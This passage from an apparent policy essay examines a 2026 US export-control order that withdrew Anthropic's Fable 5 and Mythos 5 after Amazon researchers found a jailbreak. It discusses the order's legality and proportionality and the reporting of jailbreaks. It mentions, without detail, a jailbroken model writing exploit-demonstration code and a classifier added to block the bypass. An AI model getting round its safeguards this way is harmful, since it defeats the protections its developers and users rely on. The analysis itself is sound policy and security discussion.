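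On June 26 Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes terms that also gave access to foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

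Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. A foreign researcher who reports a significant jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore expect American officials to hear of it. Unlike China's general law, this is one company's promise, but Anthropic made it under considerable pressure.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order's licence requirement applied to the two models by name. The order did not restrict knowledge of the jailbreak, so Anthropic was free to show Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls. On June 15, while the models were still off, she described the researchers' technique in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, and reporters repeated it. The public could read about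 the technique two weeks before Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a classifier to block it.

Her article gave attackers no immediate help, because nobody could use Fable 5. Withdrawing a hosted model stops everyone who knows how to jailbreak it, including people who found the method on their own and never signed an agreement. But it takes the model away from every honest user, and it is impossible with an open-weight model.

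### Whether the order was lawful and proportionate

Lutnick acted under the same export regulations that Bernstein and Junger had challenged. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis was plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay was more sceptical, noting that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but covered foreigners from every country. A company sued over the order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

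The government argued that the jailbreak was dangerous and that Anthropic would not deal with it. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the basis for this suspicion was unclear.

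Anthropic's strongest reply came from its tests. In one case, the jailbroken Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself, so they were not independent. But dozens of security experts signed an open letter making a similar argument, and Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, thought it showed only ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

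The order also covered more than the jailbreak could justify. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also cut off security teams using Mythos 5, a version that already lacked some of those safeguards. Officials had a separate concern about those teams. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom, the company widely named in reports, denied any such link. This concern was a reason to review the list, but not to cut off every defender on it.

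On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate. The government could have given Anthropic a few days to build a classifier, or restricted only Fable 5. It may have had secret evidence of something worse. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments did not have to review it, so fewer people had a chance to question that evaluation.

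The episode may also make companies more cautious about sharing jailbreaks. Amazon told Anthropic about a weakness, as a responsible finder should, and a few days later Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks. Another developer might prefer that its partners test less or sign an NDA forbidding them to tell the government.
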